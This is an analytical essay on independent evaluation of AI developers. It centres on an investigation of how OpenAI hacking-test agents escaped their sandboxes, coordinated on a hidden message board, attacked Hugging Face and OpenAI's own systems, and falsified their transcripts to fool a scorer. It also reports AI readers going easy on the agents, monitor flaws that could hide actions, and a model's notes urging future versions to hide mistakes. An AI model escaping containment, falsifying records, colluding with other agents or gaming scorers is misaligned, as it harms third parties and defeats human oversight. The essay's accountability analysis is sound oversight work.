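Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that verification is the wrong priority for now. She says companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate the important questions and publish as much evidence as they can. Readers would have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions themselves and tell a rigorous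 investigator from one who was too friendly to the company.

This is a good argument for broad studies such as the *Frontier Risk Report*, even where they fall short of an audit. It is less convincing as a reason to postpone verification, because some claims are already precise enough to check. For example, METR found the mistake in Anthropic's statement about its survey by asking about individual answers.

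An evaluator can do the same in a broad study without verifying everything. METR's conclusions depend much more on some company statements than on others. To check the statement about training, METR could ask to see the code that rewarded one model during training. To check the list of incidents, it could compare a company's monitoring alerts from a random week with the incidents reported for that week. Checks like these would be easier with the employee-like access that a METR team began to receive in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

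## The investigation of the Hugging Face incident: incomplete and falsified records

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym, each in a sealed environment without internet access. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server and to reach the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI realised four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

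### The terms of the investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly every transcript the investigators read came from its last week. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. One of the seven, whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour, was included at OpenAI's request.

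The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had investigated. It also left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of its scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Like METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the public report includes a statement summarizing its redactions. The investigators also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement during editing.

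### How the first data proved incomplete

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Searching this way is a sensible way to find the worst behaviour quickly, but it can miss agents that took part without using the expected words.

The investigators could check for missing transcripts because OpenAI also gave them a copy of the message board. On their second visit they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the agent for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for agents that the search had missed, the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the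 activity that the investigators were trying to explain.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back in mid-August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It used a simpler selection rule this time, searching for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the location of the message board. The investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files.

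They drew another 100 messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more, which left one untraced. Suppose that a share p of all messages came from agents outside the set. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains no more than one such message is

(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99.

This falls to 5% when p is about 4.7%. The sample therefore supports the investigators' view that agents in their set wrote over 95% of the messages. The transcripts recorded slightly over 90% of those agents' activity. Some transcripts ended early, and others had gaps where an agent's environment had restarted.

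With the fuller set of records, the investigators could see who had written and read each message, follow a project from one agent to the next, and work out the order of events. After the second visit, they had still been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the transcripts, so a report based on the earlier data would have missed the falsification.

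Both the selection of transcripts and the test of their completeness relied on the message board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from the transcripts, and the test would not detect its absence. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reported. An auditor could sample those actions from Hugging Face's records and look for each one in the transcripts. Any action without a match would point to a missing agent or a gap in a transcript.

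The board may also be incomplete. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the server that held it. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and they thought the copy was unlikely to have changed much.

### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries that agents had created on purpose. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they developed ways to make a transcript show something that had not happened.

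Every falsification Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test. They found no case in which an agent had changed earlier entries in the transcripts they read, and the agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people.

The figure of 96 is a minimum because the automated search that produced it missed several cases the investigators already knew about. Skilful falsifications would also be the hardest to find. The investigators argue that if agents had falsified records on a large scale, some moderately ambitious attempts would probably have turned up. This is reasonable, since the agents shared their techniques freely on the message board. But the investigators did not search the board thoroughly for reports of success, and they could not rule out falsification that left no trace.

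OpenAI is more reassuring in its own technical report, where it states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, or if OpenAI means that no agent changed an entry after it was made. OpenAI does not say which explanation applies. An auditor could settle this by comparing several of the 96 transcripts with the graders' logs of the same runs.

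### A record that the agents cannot write to

Tamper-evident logging would not have solved this problem, because the entries were already false when the software logged them. Suppose a transcript shows an agent running a permitted command on its practice target and receiving the expected answer, but the command never ran. An auditor would need a second record to discover this, such as the target machine's own list of the commands it received.

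The tested system must not be able to write to that second record. The agents broke out of their test environments into the surrounding virtual machines and gained administrator rights over a shared server, so they might have been able to alter a log kept in either place. It would be safer to send each entry immediately to a separate system that the agents cannot log in to, and that accepts new entries but blocks changes to existing ones. Some entries should come from equipment outside the test, such as network gateways, because a machine under an agent's control can send false entries.

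Hugging Face's records helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the attackers. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account. Because the two companies had gathered this evidence separately, the match was much stronger evidence than anything in either company's files alone. Later that month, network traffic similarly exposed UK AISI's agents.

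### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person around 50 hours to read. Three people could not read over a thousand such transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

These agents searched the full set twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to alert a human. They explained what was happening in each passage they picked out and rated its importance from one to five. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, then wrote up their conclusions. They produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to use much of the analysis from some of the searches.

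The AI readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI readers also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

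The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence, although it was one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. They did not catch it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

Small changes in the AI readers' instructions could also alter a result considerably. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some earlier searches with looser definitions gave a figure of around 50%. An auditor who relies on such a percentage needs to see the exact instructions that produced it.

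An auditor can check an AI reader by giving it transcripts for which the auditor already knows the answer. If it finds 45 of 50 known falsifications, it may be missing about one in ten of the others. This estimate will be too optimistic if the known cases are easier to spot than the unknown ones, which is likely when the known cases are all obvious tests.

People can also read a random sample of the material in which the AI found nothing. If someone read 60 of the roughly 1,200 transcripts not counted as falsified and found no false entries, the formula from the payroll example shows that up to 4.9% of them, or about 59, could still contain some. Reading 60 transcripts of a million tokens each would take about 3,000 hours. Sampling short passages would be more practical, although the investigators often could not understand passages without their context.

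A model from another developer could repeat the search, and people could then read the passages where the two models disagreed. This would reduce the risk that a model protects copies of itself, though both models might overlook the same things.

Some checks do not need an AI to read the transcripts. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them, then compared their estimates with exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. If there were a reliable second record of what the other machine received, ordinary software could compare it with every command in a transcript.

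The investigators could not have done the work in the time available without AI, but they thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day the investigators published theirs. OpenAI had sources that the investigators lacked, including its security alerts, server records and training runs. It could therefore cover a longer period, from the first file that agents wrote to the server in April to the shutdown of the models in July. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped to validate the main findings.

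The two reports agree on much of what happened. In both, an unreleased research model, built to be highly persistent, did most of the damage, and impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would be, because OpenAI supplied the investigators' data and used their findings in its own report. The investigators did not see that report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

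The reports differ over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. An AI reader examined 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, but the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The order of events is better evidence for their view, because the agents had already worked out how to generate a correct answer to any task days before the attack, within hours of setting up the message board.

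OpenAI also describes warnings that its staff received before the attack. On 27 June, an alert led them to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator rights on it, so they took it offline. OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

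According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. An auditor would ask for the alert, the notes of the staff on call and the name of whoever approved the restart. These could show whether the right people never received the warning or saw it and misjudged it. The investigators' agreement did not cover these records, so the public has only OpenAI's account. OpenAI was still reviewing its handling of the early signals.

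Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out other omissions. OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, and its only sample message was hypothetical, although its staff had shown real ones at a security conference. Hugging Face had included code and evidence from its systems in its own account. Wijk and colleagues supply some of the missing material by printing many of the agents' messages and summarising their instructions. The agents were told to use one specified weakness in each target and warned that other approaches would fail. Without the prompt's full wording, readers can't judge how much it contributed to the incident.

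OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying what the agents had done. A test on incidents that the monitor's designers had not seen would be better evidence, because it is easier to detect an incident they have already studied.

### The access METR had asked for

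Critics objected that three people investigating seven questions were too small a team for such a serious event. They wanted outsiders to examine the whole period, including the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Some also disputed the word "independent", because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the same people again. One critic wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom similar to that of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

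The investigators wrote in their report that the broader datasets "greatly strengthened" its scientific value. They wrote this before the criticism, and it does not address most of that criticism, but the history of the data supports the claim. The investigators measured how much was missing, OpenAI confirmed the problem with a larger sample, and the company then voluntarily supplied most of what they asked for. After the first visit, the investigators had proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue without it. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying that the full set would take much longer to assemble.

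METR's July proposal, summarised by The Decoder, set out what a thorough investigation would need. The table compares those requirements with what the investigators had in August.

| METR's July proposal | Access in the August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with slightly over 90% of the activity on the message board |
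| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of training data for similar incidents | None; the origins of the behaviour were outside the scope |
| For deeper inquiries, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | None, for the same reason |

METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August report established those facts well, but it could not explain why the models behaved as they did, which matters most for preventing a repeat. OpenAI studied this question itself and reported that agents' attempts to probe systems outside their tasks had increased during one of the research model's training runs. No outside investigator has published a check of that result against the training records.

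OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the research model either, because it had encrypted the model and restricted access after the incident. This was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it also prevents anyone from testing explanations for the attack. If investigators could run the model on an isolated machine, they could give some copies only solvable tasks and others only impossible ones. Comparing how often each group tried to break out would show how much the impossible tasks contributed.

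## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. On 12 September 2026, less than three weeks after they published their report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more lasting arrangement in an essay that asked AI companies to slow down. The first step of his plan was to have evaluators work inside the leading developers, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports. He named METR as a suitable choice, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge, promising evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

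Until then, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, developers had usually called in outsiders after most of a model's training and shortly before its release. An evaluator brought in that late can test the finished model but cannot see how it came to behave as it does. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave the example of a test for whether a model resists shutdown. Only someone with the training data and test logs can find out whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test.

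Outsiders can check Altman's promise. Employees can usually open many internal documents, ask colleagues questions and read the company's message channels. The agreements that followed show how much of this access each company gave its evaluators.

### A first trial and a dispute over publication

METR and Redwood Research had already tried a small version of this at OpenAI. Between 21 July and 11 August, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

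METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked the repairs.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell how much the unpublished pages would change their understanding of the findings. METR and Redwood expected later evaluations to be more open.

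Publication was also the main difficulty in the talks that followed the September pledges. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared findings would leak trade secrets. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters follow-up carried by NDTV, explains that this was hard to settle because the information a company most wants to protect may also be needed to judge how dangerous its models are. For example, the amount of computing power used in a training run could help a rival copy it, but an evaluator needs the same figure to work out why models are improving.

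One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as they went on. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and let evaluators publish promptly and disclose redactions and limits on their access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluator. First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and also get access like an employee's.

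Only METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

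The exception for architecture is the most likely to affect a safety judgement, because a model's design can determine, for instance, how much reasoning it can do without writing anything down. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic reports that the company will generally try to share architectural details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. METR therefore has to request them, and Anthropic decides whether to share them.

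Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, these are categories such as the three that METR's staff cannot see. Defining the categories in advance prevents Anthropic from inventing a new reason to remove an embarrassing finding after reading it. How much Anthropic can remove depends largely on how the categories treat computing and training methods, which it also regards as commercially sensitive.

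METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. The six members of the embedded team also must not share what they learn with METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but a colleague reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports may, for example, keep relying on an incident list that the team has found to be incomplete.

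SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said that once this review is finished, it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

That tier falls short of Anthropic's own standard, which says that an evaluator of its most capable models should have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. An evaluator who needs approval to publish does not have that freedom. If a first-tier review never appears, the public cannot tell whether the evaluator is late or Anthropic disliked the result.

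Faculty, the AI business of the large consultancy Accenture, is arranging to evaluate Anthropic's models, attack their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Consultancies normally work for a fee, which raises a question about independence. Clubic describes Anthropic's condition as no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it, whereas Punto Informatico interprets it as ruling out any funding. Accenture could take a fee and still meet the condition as Clubic describes it, because one client would provide a small part of its income.

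Financial auditors take fees from the companies they audit, so Accenture's findings could still have value if Anthropic paid it a fee. Readers would need to know how large the fee was, who could cancel the contract and what else Accenture hoped to sell to Anthropic.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which does not choose its examiner, Anthropic chose METR, and no regulator required it to let METR in.

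### What METR could publish in November

METR's best-known findings on Anthropic since then came from a separate project, a study published on 5 November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedded evaluator programme and was not part of it. METR's inquiry into the year's hacking incidents is also separate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

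The study is still the best available example of what deep access can add. METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed its researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already estimated, in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, that progress had become 1.7 times as fast. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR estimated 1.9 times. Its estimate was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models, which an outsider with access only to public models could not have added.

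The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's uncertainty. METR's 95% confidence interval for the index was 1.5 to 2.8, and it thought the true figure for Anthropic's overall progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate improvement on other tasks.

METR also saw informal polls on the company's internal Slack, in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the estimates as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

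Anthropic negotiated broader redaction rights for this study than it has over the embedded team. It could remove any non-public information, and it used that right heavily. For example, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible obstacles to further progress. METR reported that it saw no major obstacle over the next 12 months, but added that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times and that it was not confident in the conclusion. Without the redacted analysis, readers cannot judge that conclusion for themselves.

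METR marked the gaps in its report with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove. Such a table shows which parts of the finding rest on METR's word, but it does not let a reader check the finding.

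### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It said they also support its commitments under the White House Accord. Each organisation has a different task.

Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. The concern has some basis, since OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave notes telling future versions to hide mistakes from users. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the four claims Apollo will assess: training did not reward subversion, demanding tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

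These claims are useful to an auditor because each could be tested and found false. To check the first, Apollo can study reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the better attempts. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see training runs with the rewards and any available reasoning. If the model often earned high rewards when it concealed an error, training encouraged concealment, even if the developer didn't intend it to.

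The claim about internal use is harder to check. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo records of behaviour that its monitors flagged, but these would not include any attempt the monitors missed. Apollo would also need a random sample of unflagged activity, drawn from a complete list of what the models did in the period.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It will receive samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within agreed limits. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. If OpenAI picks the checkpoints, METR will not be able to tell how common a problem was across the run.

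Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any of the four sets of terms. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The work lasts six weeks from early December, and both sides intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help monitor training runs and find faults in them. It will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks, fairly, that this looks much like contract work. The work may make models safer, but helping a company improve its product is different from checking its claims about that product.

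The table compares the three sets of terms with the most publicly available detail. A dash means that the announcements and news reports named above give no specifics on that point.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | — | Four months | Six weeks |
| Documents | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's risk teams, with three exceptions | Code, data and training records relevant to the four claims | Selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
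| Models | Similar to the risk teams' access | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | A handful, at least one of them internal-only |
| Conversations with staff | Employees may talk to METR as to a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others | — |
| Internal messages | — | No access to Slack, according to a critic | No access to Slack, according to a critic |
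| Payment | METR accepts none | — | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Approval of the evaluator's staff | — | — | OpenAI reviews and approves each person |
| Further requests | Anthropic decides whether to share architecture | — | OpenAI decides; Transluce will publish what it asked for and the answers |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
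| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | Transluce controls the text but may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Escalation | — | — | OpenAI's executives, then a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo when supplying it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens OpenAI's intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. Apollo cannot easily enforce that promise, since a damaging training record is usually also intellectual property. Requiring OpenAI to give its reason in writing each time, before Apollo finishes its report, would help.

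### When an employee tells Apollo something

Apollo may publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI confirms it in writing, which the agreement calls an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team changed the rewards halfway through a training run because the model had begun to hide failed tests. Apollo can look for the change in the code and training records. If it finds the change, it has better evidence than the engineer's memory and can publish without asking anyone.

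If the records are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI formally confirms something, someone is accountable for it if it proves false. But Apollo is checking OpenAI's own claim, so a confirmation is most convincing when it goes against OpenAI's interests. For example, an admission that the model hid failed tests is more convincing than a denial.

If OpenAI declines, Apollo's readers will learn only that it declined to confirm something. A financial auditor, by contrast, would record the engineer's account in her working papers, where a later reviewer could find it. Apollo could tell readers more by publishing how many confirmations it asked for. One refusal out of thirty requests might reflect a trade secret, but twenty would suggest that the company was controlling the findings.

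A request for confirmation can also expose the person who spoke. If only three engineers worked on the training run, their manager may soon guess which of them talked to Apollo. According to the NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, the assessors must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list. Employees who have seen something wrong may well be the least willing to talk on those terms. Apollo can reduce the risk of exposing someone by searching the records first and asking for confirmation of several facts together.

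### Results that Transluce cannot publish

Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models. Suppose Transluce has 100 known cases of deception from a released model and 100 from an internal one. OpenAI's test misses five of the first group and forty of the second. Transluce could publish only the first result, and the public would conclude that the test works well, even though it misses far more deception in the newer, internal model.

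Unreleased models matter a great deal to the public. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. Such a ban would also remove findings like the one in METR's November study, where the estimate of Anthropic's progress rose above the published estimate only when unreleased models were counted.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for some secrecy. Test results could reveal to competitors how good its next model is, and OpenAI may fix a fault before any customer encounters it. Delaying publication would protect those interests as well as banning it does. Transluce could publish the results when OpenAI released the model, or after a fixed number of months if it never did. Transluce did not say in its announcement whether the ban ends when the model is released.

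The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work, will receive the complete report, including the unpublished results. Its members may be able to act on the forty missed cases, but outsiders will not know whether they did. Transluce could at least publish a hash of the complete report on the day of delivery, so that a court or regulator that obtained the report years later could check that it was the original.

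### Saying what the limits did to a conclusion

Both companies let evaluators describe how restrictions affected their work. Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. This is an improvement on the July trial, in which METR and Redwood lacked that freedom.

An outside evaluator's report can look complete when it doesn't disclose which requested evidence the lab did not supply. If Transluce asked for transcripts from twelve training runs and OpenAI supplied nine, the report might describe nine well-behaved runs without mentioning the other three. Disclosing the missing runs would let readers ask whether the conclusion would hold if all three had gone badly.

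Transluce has promised to report what it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. The list will be most useful if it gives the date of each request, the reason for each refusal and the conclusion each refusal affects. A general statement that OpenAI declined some requests would be of little use. The list will also omit any records Transluce didn't know about, and an evaluator with six weeks may not know what to ask for.

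The evaluator still has to judge how much a missing record matters, and may be reluctant to accuse its host. METR has admitted that its relations with developers affected how willing it was to object to redactions. A list of the evaluator's requests and the answers it received depends less on its judgement than a general statement that the limits on its access were unimportant.

### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

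NPR reported that many safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to internal Slack.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to more employees and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models.

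Their access goes well beyond what most outside evaluators had a year earlier, but it is not what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo considers employee-level access necessary for a fully independent assessment. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, though he welcomes the agreements as a possible step toward something better.

A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed that its staff could talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague. OpenAI could have started from those terms, so the absence of standards does not explain the restrictions on conversation.

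The complaint about narrow scope is weaker. In four months, six people cannot examine everything a large company does, and investigating four precise claims will probably produce firmer conclusions than a general inquiry into safety. Scope matters less than whether Apollo can see all the evidence relevant to each claim. If a training record refers to a decision that staff made in Slack, Apollo needs to read that discussion.

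For example, Slack messages from 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, might show why OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the hacking test could continue. OpenAI has good reason not to open every channel, since staff use them to discuss customers, legal advice and their health. It could instead let an assessor search one project's channels between two dates, and have someone remove private material and keep a list of what they removed.

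### AEF-1 and conflicts of interest

Readers can weigh an evaluator's findings only if they know the conditions it worked under. Transluce will describe its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI. The standard, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, ends with a checklist for the evaluator to complete.

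Among other conditions, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. One checklist item, for example, is whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor. The checklist lets a reader compare two reports without searching each one for the same facts.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the questions miss obvious conflicts. The employment question covers only the present, so an evaluator who left the developer last month, finished a consulting contract last week or has a job offer from the company can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

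Bak-Coleman's most telling example comes from METR's November study of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the question about simultaneous employment was still correctly answered "no" because it doesn't cover job talks. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures as his source for the talks, so METR does not appear to have hidden them. AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose conflicts of interest, which should cover such talks, but a specific question about them would leave less to the evaluator's judgment.

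He also found that a former OpenAI employee had contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, although the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention that person's former job. Barring such people completely would be a mistake, because few others have experience training a leading model. Bak-Coleman cites a compromise in the rules that two American heart associations use for their guideline panels. A member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. A former employee could likewise explain the developer's systems while others on the team wrote the conclusions.

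Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire will now work inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but AEF-1's rule against financial control covers only the developer under evaluation, which here is OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, The Information has also reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible future sale still gives it a reason to keep OpenAI happy, and readers should know about that.

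### Dependence on the next invitation

More broadly, Bak-Coleman argues that developers have captured the evaluators through donors and a steady exchange of staff. METR takes no payment from developers and announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not depend on any one company's fees. But donors can own shares in AI companies, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 does not require those stakes to be disclosed. Naming large donors with such holdings in each report would take little effort.

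METR's record does not look like that of a captured organisation. In November it published findings that Anthropic was speeding up while the company's chief executive was calling for a slowdown, and that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. Both findings were awkward for Anthropic because it was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. They show that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions, but not which criticisms it softened or left out.

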